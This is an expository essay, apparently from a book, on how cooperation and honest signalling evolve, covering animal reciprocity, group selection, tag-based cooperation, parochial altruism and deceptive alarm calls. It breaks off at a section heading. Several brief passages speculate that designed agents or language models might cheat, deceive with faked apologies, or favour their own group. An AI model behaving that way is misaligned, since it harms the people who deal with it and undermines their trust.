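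Pied flycatchers drive off owls by mobbing them, and neighbouring pairs often join in. *The psychology of reciprocal altruism* (Stevens and Duque, 2016) describes a 2008 experiment in which Krams and colleagues tested whether wild flycatchers return this help without training. The researchers placed a model owl near one pair's nest. One neighbouring pair came to help, but another did not because the researchers were holding it captive. When owls later appeared at both neighbours' nests, 30 of 32 pairs went to help the neighbours that had helped them, two stayed at home, and none helped the neighbours that had been held captive.

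Carter recounts a later experiment in which the researchers again removed a neighbouring pair but sometimes played recordings of its alarm calls, so that it seemed to be present but unwilling to help. Flycatchers afterwards helped that pair in only 2 of 20 cases, compared with 20 of 21 when no calls had been played and the pair had seemed absent. They seemed to distinguish neighbours that were unwilling to help from those that were unable to. This may also be why Carter's bats kept feeding partners that had missed a donation.

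### The dispute over how common reciprocity is

The zoologist Tim Clutton-Brock argued in 2009 that simpler explanations could account for the supposed cases of reciprocity in animals. Some help goes to relatives. Some brings the helper an immediate benefit, as when two animals hunt better together. In other cases the helper benefits later, but only as a by-product of something the recipient does for itself. Biologists call this pseudo-reciprocity. A starling that helps to raise a neighbour's chick may be safer in the larger group that results, although neither the neighbour nor the chick does anything to repay it. Unlike in reciprocity, the recipient has no temptation to cheat, because it benefits the helper by pursuing its own interests.

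The same doubt applies to the flycatchers. *Game theory in biology* (2023) points out that a bird that joins an existing mob runs less risk than the bird that started it, and gains if the predator leaves the area. Carter describes an experiment that separates the two explanations by varying the distance between nests. When the nests were 20 to 24 metres apart, flycatchers joined in whether or not the neighbour had helped before, presumably because the owl threatened them too. At 69 to 84 metres, they helped only neighbours that had helped them. Reciprocity seems to have mattered where the immediate benefit was too small to justify helping.

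Clutton-Brock also objected that nobody had shown that the helper suffers a net loss by helping. Carter replies that such a loss is almost impossible to demonstrate if energy, risk and lost opportunities do not count, and that it makes no sense to look for a loss over the whole lifetime, since reciprocity is supposed to prevent one. He is convincing about lifetimes, but it is still reasonable to ask what an animal would have gained by refusing, and the studies differ on this. A bat gives up blood that it may need to survive the next night, whereas Engelhardt's rats gave up nothing by jointly pulling the tray.

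Another objection is that animals may lack the abilities that reciprocity requires. Jeffrey Stevens and the psychologist Marc Hauser argued in 2004 that these may include judging quantities, estimating time, detecting cheats, remembering reputations and resisting immediate rewards. Stevens and Duque report that most animals, offered a choice between a little food now and more later, typically wait only seconds or minutes, even when waiting longer would get them more food over time. When experimenters made blue jays more patient, the birds cooperated reliably with a partner that returned cooperation. These findings don't make it likely that a starling helps at a nest because it expects help nine months later.

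Even people have trouble remembering who cooperated with them. In an experiment by Stevens and three colleagues in 2011, participants had to remember whether each of several partners had cooperated last time. They made more mistakes when they had more partners and when they had dealt with other partners in between. In computer simulations with errors as frequent as theirs, tit for tat did not evolve easily.

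An animal can return favours without keeping accounts. Earl and colleagues point out that it only needs to learn to associate particular partners with good or bad experiences, which a great many species can do. Reciprocity doesn't even require a brain, according to Carter, who cites plants that give fewer resources to root bacteria that provide nothing in return. He counts any help that depends on past or expected returns as reciprocity, and by that definition it is common. There is little evidence for it outside humans under a narrower definition, which requires an animal to match its partner's last move. *Game theory in biology* describes the issue as unsettled, with a growing tendency to consider alternatives.

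### Emotions that regulate exchange

Trivers suggested that people return favours largely because of emotions, and that these emotions evolved because they regulate exchange. The table follows Stevens and Duque's account.

| Emotion | When it arises | Effect on exchange |
|---|---|---|
| Liking | A partner has been helpful | Encourages further help and friendship |
| Sympathy | Someone is in need | Directs help to where it is most useful |
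| Gratitude | Someone has helped | Prompts repayment, in proportion to what the help cost and achieved |
| Guilt | One has cheated, or is thinking of it | Deters cheating, or prompts amends afterwards |
| Moralistic anger | A partner has cheated | Ends one-sided help and frightens or harms the cheat |

Together these emotions could produce much the same behaviour as the successful strategies in computer tournaments. Gratitude leads people to return help, and anger leads them to retaliate. Guilt leads someone who has wronged a partner to make amends instead of starting a feud, much like contrite tit for tat. Trivers argued that harsh punishment for a small offence, which can seem excessive, could still benefit the punisher if it secured cooperation in many later dealings. It is easier to accept that these emotions affect exchange today than to establish that they evolved for it, because guilt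 and sympathy are also useful within families.

In calculated reciprocity, an individual keeps track of what each partner did, what it was worth and what is still owed. In attitudinal reciprocity, help improves the recipient's attitude towards the helper, and the recipient then treats the helper better. The recipient can forget the separate favours as long as the attitude remains. If the attitude changes slowly, cooperation can survive mistakes, but a partner can also get away with moderate cheating. Suppose that an animal helps any partner that has helped it in at least half of their last twenty dealings. After twenty favours in a row, it would tolerate ten refusals in a row, so an accidental refusal would not make it stop helping. But a partner could also refuse every second time and still keep receiving help.

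Human friendship works more like this than like bookkeeping. Carter notes that people keep closer track of favours from strangers than from friends, and that an offer of immediate repayment may offend a friend, perhaps because it suggests the relationship is about to end. But friends do notice a lasting imbalance.

There is little direct evidence about what moves other animals to return favours. Carter gave vampire bats oxytocin, a hormone involved in social bonding, through the nose. Treated bats made larger food donations, and treated females groomed their partners more, but the treatment did not affect whether a bat shared food at all. In McGetrick's study, dogs' salivary oxytocin did not change after another dog had fed them. These results are at most a clue to the mechanism, and they cannot show whether a bat feels anything like gratitude.

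An animal's attitude toward a partner can also depend on how useful that partner is. In another experiment that Carter describes, researchers gave one low-ranking vervet monkey the ability to open a food container for her whole group. The others soon groomed her far more, relative to how much she groomed them. When a second female could open a container too, the first female's ratio fell by about half. The monkeys may have calculated what each female was worth, or they may have come to like whoever they associated with food. So even an animal that isn't calculating may abandon a partner that stops being useful, and attitudinal reciprocity is not proof of a social drive.

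### Emotions as commitments

Liking and gratitude can lead an animal to return favours even if it has little ability to foresee the benefits. The economist Robert Frank argued in *Passions Within Reason* (1988) that emotions also help people who can foresee the consequences, because a person known to act against short-term interest gains opportunities that a calculating person cannot get.

The investment game from the first section shows how. If the investor adds the $4, the partner can split $20 evenly or keep it all. An investor will not add it for a partner known to care only about money, so that partner ends up with just the $4 that grows from the original $1. Another partner might feel so guilty about keeping the $20 that the extra $10 would not be worth it. If the investor can recognise this, the investor adds the $4 and each ends up with $10, so the guilt-prone partner earns $6 more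 than the selfish one.

The selfish partner cannot close this gap by being cleverer. Promising to share would not help, and neither would sincerely planning to share to get the extra $6, because once the investor has paid, that reason is gone and the partner gets $10 more by keeping the money. Only a partner with another reason to share will do so.

Anger can solve a similar problem. A calculating victim would let a small theft go if recovering the property was more trouble than it was worth, so a thief would have nothing to fear. Someone known to pursue thieves no matter how much trouble it takes is a less attractive victim, and may rarely have to do it. Stevens and Duque likewise describe anger as an honest signal of an intention to punish.

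An obvious objection is that a selfish partner could imitate the signs of guilt without feeling any. The investor would then add the $4 and the mimic would keep all $20, twice what the honest partner gets. If investors cannot tell the two apart, mimics should become more common. Let *p* be the share of partners who are honest. An investor who adds the $4 gets 10*p* on average. One who holds it back has 4 + 2*p*, since an honest partner still splits the $4 that comes from the original dollar. Adding the money is better only if

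10*p* > 4 + 2*p*, or *p* > 1/2

Once mimics make up half of all partners, investors have no reason to trust anyone. The honest partner then gets $2 and the mimic $4, so guilt is now a disadvantage.

Frank's answer is that emotions come with signs that are hard to produce at will, such as blushing and certain facial expressions. These signs can favour honesty even if mimics sometimes fake them successfully. Suppose that investors always recognise honest partners and detect a mimic with probability *d*. A mimic gets $4 if detected and $20 if not, which averages 20 − 16*d* dollars. This is less than the honest partner's $10 if *d* exceeds 5/8. Frank expected some mimics to persist, because people who rarely meet them have little reason to look closely, which lets mimics spread again. Why such signs should stay hard to fake is part of the broader question of how honest signals evolve.

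He also argued that emotions can discourage cheating even if other people cannot detect them. People tend to overvalue immediate rewards, so even someone who would benefit from a good reputation may cheat when tempted. Guilt is also immediate, so it can offset the temptation.

An agent that can calculate consequences, remember every dealing and wait for its reward does not need gratitude to return favours when another meeting is likely enough, or guilt to keep it from acting impatiently. The studies of bats and starlings cannot show otherwise, because these animals' attitudes towards their partners may substitute for calculations they cannot make.

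In a single dealing that nobody can check, by contrast, calculating better only shows the agent more clearly that it gains by cheating. Frank's argument gives such an agent a reason to want a disposition to share, but only if others can recognise it. That disposition is hard to recognise in an agent that communicates only in words, because the agent can write an apology as easily as any other sentence. An enforceable contract could also make a purely selfish agent share, if it took more than $10 from a partner who kept the money. Natural selection could preserve guilt only if people who felt it did well enough on average, but a designer can build an agent that shares even when nobody can recognise its disposition and it loses by sharing.

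## Why do cooperators favour their own group?

Gratitude and guilt can sustain cooperation between particular partners. Helping can also spread because groups with many helpers outgrow other groups, even though free-riders do better than helpers within each group. Suppose twenty animals live in two groups of ten, and each would have two offspring if nobody helped. Each helper gives up one offspring, and its help adds two, shared equally among all ten members of its group. The figures below are averages.

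| | Helpers at the start | Offspring per helper | Offspring per free-rider | Helpers in the next generation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Group 1** | 9 of 10 (90%) | 2.8 | 3.8 | 25.2 of 29 (87%) |
| **Group 2** | 1 of 10 (10%) | 1.2 | 2.2 | 1.2 of 21 (6%) |
| **Both groups** | 10 of 20 (50%) | | | 26.4 of 50 (53%) |

The helpers' share falls in both groups but rises in the population as a whole, because the group with more helpers grows faster. The overall share rises only if the groups differ enough. If one group had started with eight helpers and the other with two, it would have fallen to 47%. The rise also can't last if the groups stay as they are, because free-riders will eventually take over Group 1 as well. Some process has to keep producing groups made up mostly of helpers.

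In a model by Traulsen and Nowak (2006), in *Evolution of cooperation by multilevel selection*, that process is the splitting of groups. A group that reaches its maximum size sometimes divides in two, and a randomly chosen group then dies out to make room. If splits are rare, either helpers or free-riders have time to take over each group completely before the next one. A single helper in a population of free-riders then has a better chance of spreading to the whole population than a mutant that behaves like everyone else if

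*b*/*c* > 1 + *N*/*m*

where *N* is the maximum group size and *m* is the number of groups. The condition assumes large numbers of both, weak selection and no migration. Helpers first have to take over their own group, where helping is purely a disadvantage, and this is harder in a large group. After that, helping is an advantage, because groups of helpers grow faster and split more often.

With a benefit of 2 and a cost of 1, selection favours helpers only if there are more groups than members in each group. In a population of 5,000, it favours them in 100 groups of 50, where the right-hand side is 1.5, but not in 50 groups of 100, where it is 3. Migration makes the condition stricter because it adds the ratio of the migration rate to the splitting rate to the right-hand side. With 100 groups of 50, one migration for every two splits is enough to remove the helpers' advantage.

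### Is this different from helping relatives?

Traulsen and Nowak considered group selection distinct from kin selection, the process behind Hamilton's rule, and challenged others to derive the same result from kin selection. Their best argument was that the usual kin selection methods identify evolutionarily stable behaviour, but stability alone does not determine what happens in a finite population, where chance also matters.

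Lehmann, Keller and colleagues (2007), in *Group selection and kin selection*, responded to the challenge by deriving the same condition with kin-selection methods that already covered finite populations. They pointed out that group members in the model are relatives. Splits and migration are so rare that everyone in a group descends from a single ancestor by the time groups compete, so their relatedness is 1, the highest possible value.

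This settles the mathematical question in favour of Lehmann and colleagues, but it doesn't make the description in terms of groups wrong. *Price's equation made clear* (2020) treats the two theories as different ways of thinking about the same process, and Kramer and Meunier consider them complementary in *Kin and multilevel selection in social evolution* (2016).

Lehmann and colleagues also explain why competition between whole groups matters. Animals that stay near their birthplace live among relatives, which favours helping, but they also compete with those relatives for food and space. In one standard model, in which all adults die after reproducing, this competition entirely cancels the benefit of helping. In Traulsen and Nowak's model it does not, because any group in the population can lose its place. Helpers there succeed by displacing other groups, so selection does not favour helping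 outsiders.

### Recognising members by a marker

Cooperators that mix with strangers could still direct their help to one another if they all carried a visible marker. Hamilton imagined a gene that gives its carriers both such a marker and a tendency to help others who have it. Biologists call this the green-beard effect, after a made-up example in which the marker is a green beard.

Riolo, Cohen and Axelrod (2001), in *Evolution of cooperation without reciprocity*, tested a similar idea in a simulation of 100 agents that could not remember past meetings or learn about each other's reputations. Each agent had a tolerance and a tag, a number between 0 and 1 that others could observe. It helped another agent only if their tags differed by no more than its tolerance. In each generation, every agent had three chances to help a randomly chosen agent. Helping lowered its own score by 0.1 and raised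 the recipient's by 1. Agents with higher scores left more offspring, which inherited their parent's tag and tolerance unless these mutated.

Over 30,000 generations, agents helped in 73.6% of these meetings on average. In a typical run, intolerant agents spread at first because they received help from tolerant ones and gave little in return. Small clusters of agents with similar tags then did well by helping each other, and one cluster soon made up 75 to 80% of the population. Tolerance within this cluster slowly drifted upwards until a less tolerant mutant appeared that received help from most members but rarely gave any. Its descendants displaced the old cluster, but cooperation recovered because they all had the same tag and so helped one another.

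The result depended on the settings. The rate of helping was only 4.3% when agents had two chances to help per generation instead of three, and 24.7% when the helper gave up half as much as the recipient gained, as in the exchange of gifts between A and B.

The biologists Gilbert Roberts and Thomas Sherratt objected in 2002 that the agents could not refuse to help others exactly like themselves. Even an agent with the lowest possible tolerance, zero, helped anyone with an identical tag. This mattered because ten generations after a cluster became dominant, 97% of its members had the same tag. When Roberts and Sherratt reran the simulation with agents that could refuse everyone, the rate of helping fell to about 1.5%. The original model's designers replied that the new version produced such agents too readily, and that cooperation could emerge if they arose less often. That is a fair point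 about how far helping fell, but the objection still stands, because a shared tag sustains cooperation only if it is a reasonably good sign that its bearer will help.

Free-riders have an incentive to break the connection between a group marker and helping. Suppose that helpers wear a red marker and help only others who wear one. Each act of help takes 1 point from the helper and gives the recipient 2, so two helpers who help each other gain 1 point each. A free-rider without the marker gets nothing, but one with it gets 2 points and gives up none. Refusing to help outsiders therefore gives free-riders a reason to fake the marker, and that reason grows stronger the more reliably the marker brings help.

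Cooperators can respond by changing their marker. In Traulsen and Nowak (2007), in *Chromodynamics of Cooperation in Finite Populations*, free-riders eventually discover each marker and destroy the cooperation that depends on it, after which a few individuals start again with another. Suppose that an individual that changes is equally likely to adopt any combination of marker and behaviour, and that such changes are rare. Cooperators are then more common than free-riders on average if

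*b*/*c* > (*K* + 1)/(*K* − 1)

where *K* is the number of possible markers. If the benefit is twice the cost, there must be at least four. This assumption suits fashions and passwords, which people can change at the same time as their behaviour. It is less realistic for genes. If separate genes control the marker and the behaviour, a mutation rarely changes both at once, and the benefit has to be many times the cost.

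A marker is impossible to fake if displaying it is already a way of cooperating. Traulsen and Nowak give the example of a social amoeba whose cells stick to others that carry the same adhesion gene. The cells both recognise and help one another by sticking together. Gruenheit, Parkinson and colleagues found a more elaborate system in the same kind of organism, in which differences in how strongly proteins bind predict which partners cooperate (*A polychromatic 'greenbeard' locus determines patterns of cooperation in a social amoeba*, 2017). Few of the signs people use to recognise their own group are so closely tied to behaviour, although some, such as an accent, are harder to copy than others.

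### Helping insiders and fighting outsiders

An animal can favour its own group without being hostile to others. In *The Coevolution of Parochial Altruism and War* (2007), the economists Jung-Kyoo Choi and Samuel Bowles simulated 20 groups of 26 people to test whether favouritism and hostility could have evolved together in early humans. Some people were altruists, who gave up 1 unit to produce 2 units that their whole group shared. Each person was also either "parochial", meaning hostile to outsiders, or tolerant. Tolerant people benefited from peaceful dealings with tolerant members of other groups. Only people who were both parochial and altruistic fought in wars.

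In the model described in *Algorithm Structure for the Coevolution of Parochial Altruism and War*, every group meets another each generation. The more parochial members the two groups have, the more likely the meeting is to be hostile, and a hostile meeting can lead to war if one side has more fighters. If fighters make up 80% of one group and 60% of the other, for example, a hostile meeting leads to war with a probability of 0.2, the difference between the two shares. The stronger group wins the war with a probability of 0.6, and otherwise there is a draw. Each fighter on either side has a 14% chance of dying. If the weaker group loses, an average of half its remaining members also die, and the winners' offspring replace the dead.

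Neither altruism nor parochialism could spread without the other. Altruists made sacrifices for benefits that others shared, and parochial people missed the gains from peaceful contact. But parochialism led to wars, and groups with many parochial altruists tended to win them and replace the losers. The simulated population therefore spent most of its time in one of two states. In the peaceful state, about 4% of people were parochial altruists and 24% of meetings between groups were hostile. In the warlike state, about two thirds of people were parochial altruists and about three quarters of meetings were hostile. The population could switch from peace to war in fewer than 200 generations, or about 5,000 years.

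A parochial altruist would have had more offspring by becoming tolerant or selfish, even after allowing for the greater risk that its group would then lose a war. Its fighting mainly benefited other parochial altruists, because the losing groups usually had fewer of them than the winning groups.

The model requires frequent and deadly wars in which the winners' descendants replace the losers. In its warlike state, 3.6% of the population died in war each generation, less than a third of an estimate for early humans that Choi and Bowles take from archaeological and ethnographic evidence. But the model also assumes part of the connection it is meant to explain, because it includes no people who deal peacefully with outsiders but fight when attacked. Such people might protect their group while keeping the benefits of peace, so the simulation does not show that altruism needs hostility. Choi and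 Bowles say that there is no evidence that the genes in their model exist, and that teaching and experience can readily redirect or override people's parochialism.

### Why people favour members of their own group

People tend to favour insiders. Choi and Bowles cite an experiment in Papua New Guinea in which people gave more to members of their own language group. They also punished outsiders more severely than insiders for being ungenerous to members of their group. But language groups have shared histories, and their members may expect to meet again, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of group membership itself.

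In the early 1970s the psychologist Henri Tajfel tried to isolate favouritism towards one's own group by using "minimal groups", which differed in little more than their labels. Schoolboys who divided money between anonymous recipients gave more to members of their own group, even though the groups were new and the boys did not know which of their schoolmates were in them. *Altruistic behavior in cohesive social groups* describes a recent version of the procedure. Participants choose the picture they prefer from each of three pairs, and the experimenters then assign them to a "Yellow" or a "Blue" group, supposedly based on their taste but actually at random.

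People may favour their own group because identifying with it leads them to value its members' welfare more than that of outsiders, or because they expect its members to favour them in return. Tajfel's design could not separate these explanations, because the people who divided the money also received money from others.

*Preferences and beliefs in ingroup favoritism* describes a 1993 experiment by David Karp, Toshio Yamagishi and two colleagues. Some participants both gave and received allocations, as in Tajfel's experiments, while others were told that they would get a fixed payment whatever anyone else decided. Those who both gave and received favoured their own group, but those with a fixed payment did not. If participants had simply cared more about insiders, the fixed payment should have made no difference.

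Later experiments varied whether the other person knew the participant's group. *Does Shared Group Membership Promote Altruism?* (Yamagishi and Mifune, 2008) used a dictator game, in which one person decides how much of a sum to give to another, who has no say. The results again supported the explanation that people favour insiders because they expect something in return, rather than because they simply prefer them. A simple preference would produce favouritism even when the recipient did not know the giver's group. *A test of the correlation between ingroup favoritism and fear of negative evaluation* (Mifune and Yamagishi, 2015) had 92 people play a prisoner's dilemma once with an insider and once with an outsider. They favoured the insider only when both players knew each other's group, and those more afraid of disapproval showed more favouritism.

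A recipient in a dictator game cannot repay the giver. Yamagishi and Mifune suggest that people treat helping an insider as a "ticket" into a system in which other members will help them later. This is indirect reciprocity limited to the group. People need not calculate the benefit, and they seem to act as if the system exists unless the situation makes it obvious that it does not. There is good evidence for this explanation in minimal groups, but it does not rule out a real preference for insiders in families, villages or nations, where people have had time to become attached to one another.

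A designer who copies the human disposition to cooperate may also copy the tendency to favour one's own group, and a language model that learns from human writing could acquire both without anyone intending it. If an agent favours insiders because it expects something in return, it might start helping outsiders once they could repay it or affect its reputation. But if it values insiders' welfare more as an end in itself, these incentives would not change that preference.

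Designers can also build agents that don't favour their own group. Kuipers's bonus for cooperating applies to every partner, but an agent with it also keeps helping partners that always defect. Limiting its help to a recognisable group of cooperators would protect it only while free-riders could not fake the group's marker.

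## What keeps animals honest when lying would pay?

A free-rider that wears a group's marker is sending a false signal. Likewise, a bird can give an alarm call when there is no predator, and a weak animal can threaten as if it were strong. Biologists call a false signal deception if it leads the receiver to act in a way that benefits the sender, whether or not the sender intends to deceive.

A signal stops working if it is deceptive too often. If animals that respond to it do worse on average than animals that ignore it, selection favours ignoring it, and once no animal responds, senders gain nothing by producing it.

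### How many false alarms a signal can survive

Suppose that fleeing costs a bird 1 unit in lost feeding time, whether or not there is a predator. Ignoring a false alarm costs nothing, but ignoring a true one costs 10 on average, because the predator sometimes catches the bird. If a share *p* of alarms are true, a bird that always flees loses 1 per alarm and a bird that never flees loses 10*p*. Fleeing is better if

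10*p* > 1, or *p* > 1/10

If ignoring a true alarm is ten times as harmful as fleeing, birds do better to flee as long as more than one alarm in ten is true. Callers can therefore give almost ninety false alarms for every ten true ones before the birds would do better to stay. When the danger is greater, fleeing remains the better choice even if more of the alarms are false. If ignoring a true alarm were a hundred times as harmful as fleeing, the threshold would fall to one true alarm in a hundred.

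Deception can persist only within this limit. *The evolution of signaling and monitoring in plant–fungal networks* models plants that can warn their neighbours of an attack. A false warning could benefit a plant by making competing neighbours waste resources on defence. But selection favoured neighbours that ignored warnings, so the false signals did not last.

### Drongos that change their call

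The fork-tailed drongo, an African bird, uses false alarms to steal food. In *Deception by Flexible Alarm Mimicry in an African Bird*, Flower, Gribble and Ridley (2014) studied 64 wild drongos in the Kalahari Desert and observed 688 attempted thefts. Drongos spend over a quarter of their time following other animals, including meerkats and birds called pied babblers. They give true alarms when they see a predator, so the babblers can spend less time on watch and more time feeding. But when a babbler finds a large piece of food, a drongo may give a false alarm and take the food when the babbler flees. Stolen food makes up 23% of what drongos eat by weight.

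A babbler that falls for a false alarm loses its meal as well as its time. If the meal is worth 4 units, fleeing from a false alarm costs 5 in all, and the babbler should flee only if

10*p* > *p* + 5(1 − *p*), or *p* > 5/14

More than about one alarm in three must now be true, so theft leaves drongos less room for deception than the simpler calculation suggests.

Drongos can get around part of this limit by varying their calls. Each has between 9 and 32 alarm calls, many of which mimic other species. Flower and colleagues played three alarms, 20 minutes apart, to each of 22 babblers that were handling food. The babblers resumed feeding sooner after the third alarm if all three were the same type, but stayed alert as long as before if the third was different. In 151 repeat attempts to steal from the same target, wild drongos changed their call about three quarters of the time. They were more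 likely to change it after a failed attempt, and doing so made the next attempt more likely to succeed.

A drongo could do all this without understanding what a babbler believes, by following a simple rule such as changing its call whenever the last one did not work. The trick may eventually stop working, since babblers might learn to ignore all of a drongo's calls or to recognise the individual drongo.

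Animals also deceive members of their own species. Wang, Kong and colleagues (2023, *Do golden snub-nosed monkeys use deceptive alarm calls during competition for food?*) filmed a band of wild monkeys with ten cameras and found that some gave deceptive alarms over food, most often adult females. The researchers found no direct evidence that the other monkeys countered the deception.

### When lying is pointless or impossible

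Some signals are honest because the sender has nothing to gain by lying. If two animals want the same outcome, each benefits when the other is well informed, so even a signal that takes no effort can be reliable. Siberian jays live in small groups that share a territory and its stored food, so a jay that tricked a member of its group would often harm an animal it depends on.

Other signals are honest because the sender cannot fake them. Biologists call such a signal an index. *The Handicap Principle* (Penn and Számadó, 2019) gives the example of toads, whose calls reliably indicate body size, probably because of their anatomy. A small toad cannot produce a large toad's call. Blushing, one of Frank's hard-to-fake signs of emotion, may be another index.

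### Handicaps and trade-offs

Many signals can be faked and are sent between animals with different interests. A male bird in poor condition, for example, would benefit if females thought he was healthy, and he might be able to grow the feathers that attract them.

In 1975 the biologist Amotz Zahavi proposed that signals such as the peacock's train are reliable because they handicap the animal that produces them. The train seems to make survival harder, so a male that survives with one has passed a test that a weaker male would have failed. Zahavi called this the handicap principle and later applied it to all communication. The biologist Richard Dawkins objected that, by the same logic, selection should favour males with only one leg and one eye. Early mathematical models did not support the principle either.

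Zahavi suggested in 1977 that males instead adjust their display to their condition, because the same display harms a weak male more than a strong one. Alan Grafen developed this idea mathematically in 1990. In his model, females cannot observe a male's quality directly, but each male's display depends on it, and increasing the display harms a low-quality male more. Better males therefore display more, and females judge them correctly. Grafen concluded that Zahavi had been right and that any signal of quality must be a handicap, and most biologists came to accept this.

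Penn and Számadó argue that Grafen's model supports only Zahavi's second idea. To see the difference, suppose females accept males that display, and acceptance is worth 10 to any male.

| Cost of display to a strong male | Cost of display to a weak male | Who displays | Does the display identify strong males? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 8 | Both | No |
| 12 | 12 | Neither | No |
| 2 | 12 | Strong males only | Yes |
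| 0 | 12 | Strong males only | Yes |
| −1 (a gain) | 12 | Strong males only | Yes |

Suppose a display brings any male a benefit of 10. If producing it harms every male by 8, weak males still gain by displaying, so the display doesn't help females tell them from strong males. A display that does strong males no harm can be reliable if it would harm weak males by more than 10, say 12. Displays are honest when the benefit outweighs the harm for strong males but not for weak ones. Weak males then don't display and never suffer the harm, so a biologist who measured only the harm from actual displays could miss what keeps them honest.

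Számadó, Zachar and colleagues (2023), in *Honesty in signalling games is maintained by trade-offs rather than costs*, proved that in a broad class of models an honest signal can have any cost, including a negative one. The signals in Grafen's model were costly because he added further assumptions, for example that the lowest-quality males send no signal and incur no cost. This refutes his conclusion that honest signals must be wasteful, but not his mathematics. Even the peacock may not fit the handicap principle, since males with longer trains take off faster than males with shorter ones.

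*Condition-dependent trade-offs maintain honest signalling* (Számadó, Samu and Takács, 2022) tested the two explanations in an experiment with 196 students in Budapest. A computer randomly assigned each sender to be "high quality" or "low quality", and the sender chose one of two meaningless symbols to show to a receiver. Every sender wanted the receiver to give them a prize of 1,200 forints, but the receiver earned money only by giving it to a high-quality sender or refusing it to a low-quality one. The experimenters varied how much more one symbol cost than the other.

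| Extra cost of the more expensive symbol | Honest signals | Correct decisions by receivers |
|---|---|---|
| None for either type of sender | 49% | 48% |
| 1,500 forints for both types | 56% | 52% |
| 1,500 for low quality, 200 for high quality | 71% | 58% |

The experimenters also varied whether high-quality senders paid to use the more expensive symbol, used it for free or received money for using it. This made no significant difference to honesty, contrary to the handicap principle. But even the best arrangement produced many dishonest signals, and receivers did only moderately better than chance.

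Some evidence seems to favour the older view. *Maynard Smith revisited* cites an experiment in which blue jays signalled honestly when signalling was burdensome and stopped doing so when it was easy. The result also fits the trade-off explanation, because making every signal more burdensome makes false ones more burdensome too.

Honest signals may not convey much information. *Effectiveness of multi-component, dynamic begging displays as honest signals of nestling hunger* (Redondo and Parejo-Pulido, 2026) studied spotless starling chicks, which beg from their parents by stretching, gaping and calling. Hungrier chicks begged more intensely, as an honest signal requires. But posture and calls together reduced uncertainty about a chick's time without food by less than 5%, and they reliably distinguished only the hungriest chicks from the least hungry.

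Partial honesty may even be more likely to evolve than handicap signalling. In one form of it, needy chicks always beg, less needy chicks sometimes do, and parents respond only some of the time. In *An Evolutionary Comparison of the Handicap Principle and Hybrid Equilibrium Theories*, Kane and Zollman (2015) simulated a signalling game in which either this arrangement or handicap signalling could evolve, and found this arrangement far more likely.

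### Receivers that disbelieve and retaliate

Receivers can also remember who has lied, or trust only certain senders, so that lying brings no benefit. Siberian jays have a call for perched hawks, but they sometimes give it when there is no hawk, to get at food on a neighbouring territory. In *Who do you trust?*, Cunha and Griesser (2021) played recordings of this call to breeding jays that were feeding alone.

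| Caller | Average time before leaving the food | Average time before returning |
|---|---|---|
| No call played | 45 seconds | 68 seconds |
| Former group member | 0.3 seconds | 437 seconds |
| Neighbour | 20 seconds | 193 seconds |
| Stranger (two experiments) | 9 and 15 seconds | 184 and 132 seconds |

The jays fled at once when they heard calls from former group members, related or not, with whom they had lived two to five years earlier. They reacted much more slowly to calls from neighbours, whom they met about once a day, so familiarity alone was not enough to earn their trust. The test with former group members involved only 12 birds, but the difference was large.

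Cunha and Griesser report that false calls occurred about every five days, while jays encountered a perched hawk only about once every eight and a half months, so there were roughly fifty false calls for each hawk. If neighbours called at every hawk, responding to them would be worthwhile only if ignoring a real hawk were more than about fifty times as harmful as fleeing. That is possible, since a hawk can kill a jay, and may be why the neighbours' calls still had some effect. In an earlier experiment, breeders accompanied by young birds fled even from strangers' calls, which deceivers could exploit. The breeders may have fled because the young learn what the call means by watching them.

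Disbelieving suspected cheats can keep communication going among agents that don't care about telling the truth. In *Self-interested agents can bootstrap symbolic communication if they punish cheaters*, Emily Wang and Luc Steels simulated ten agents that had to develop shared names for ten objects. In each round, one agent knew which of two objects hid a prize and sent a word to another, which chose an object. The sender earned 0.6 if it helped the receiver find the prize, but 1 if it misled it. Agents remembered how others had treated them and played a version of tit for tat, deceiving or disbelieving those that seemed to have cheated them.

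After about 5,000 rounds, the agents agreed on a name for every object, even though many pairs were still deceiving each other. When receivers believed every message, the agents developed no common vocabulary. They could still agree when one agent always lied as a sender, but three such agents made agreement much harder. As with tit for tat in the prisoner's dilemma, this protection depended on repeated dealings between agents that could recognise one another.

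Retaliation can also be physical. The biologist Magnus Enquist modelled contests in which both weak and strong animals could signal strength. A weak animal that pretended to be strong might frighten off other weak animals, but it risked a fight with a strong one. If such a fight was damaging enough, honest signalling was stable even though the signals took no effort to make.

The bluestreak cleaner wrasse cheats less when cheating is riskier. This fish eats parasites off larger "client" fish, but it can gain more by cheating and biting off some of their mucus too. Clients respond by chasing the cleaner or swimming away, and cleaners take more mucus when clients can do neither. They also cheat predators, which could eat them, less often than harmless clients. Treating small clients well seems to attract larger ones, which the cleaner then often cheats, so in that case its good behaviour is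 a deceptive signal.

### Is honesty a drive?

These animals show little sign of a general drive to be truthful. The same drongo gives true alarms and false ones, depending on whether there is food to steal. Jays deceive neighbours but have less reason to deceive their own group. A toad's anatomy makes its call reliable, and hunger may simply trigger a chick's begging. In each case, shared interests, physical limits or the responses of receivers can explain the honesty. A jay might still be honest with its companions because it is attached to them, but that attachment would not make it truthful with other birds.

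People are different in at least one respect, because many avoid lying even when nobody can catch them. In a common experiment, participants roll a die in private and report the result, and higher reports earn more money. Experimenters cannot tell whether any one person lied, but they can compare a group's reports with what honest rolls would produce. *Preferences for Truth-Telling* (Abeler, Nosenzo and Raymond, 2019) combined 90 such studies with more than 44,000 participants. On average, people gave up about three quarters of what they could have gained by lying. If a die paid one dollar per point, the average payout would be $3.50 if everyone were honest and $6 if everyone cared only about money. The result corresponds to an average of about $4.10.

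Abeler and his colleagues concluded from further experiments that people want both to be honest and to be seen as honest. The desire to be seen as honest can explain why some participants lie by reporting a five when a six would pay more. This concern for reputation might disappear if nobody would ever hear the report. The desire to be honest, by contrast, is a social drive, though not a universal one, since some participants lie for as much money as they can get.

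People may also be honest in the laboratory out of habit, because lies are often discovered outside it. Such a habit is as useful to listeners as a drive to be honest. Either is especially valuable in language, where lying usually takes no more effort than telling the truth. Listeners who had to check every statement would lose much of the benefit of being told anything. A speaker's aversion to lying lets them rely on statements they cannot check, although they still need some way to recognise people without that aversion.

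## Can agents that care only about themselves cooperate?

An agent that cares only about its own points can cooperate without a social drive if defecting wouldn't earn it more. People who argue for built-in drives assume that such an agent will free-ride or deceive whenever that earns it more points, because it has no guilt, loyalty or aversion to lying to restrain it. Defecting always earns more in a single prisoner's dilemma, but the people who set up dealings between agents can often arrange them so that it doesn't.

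### Cooperating until betrayed

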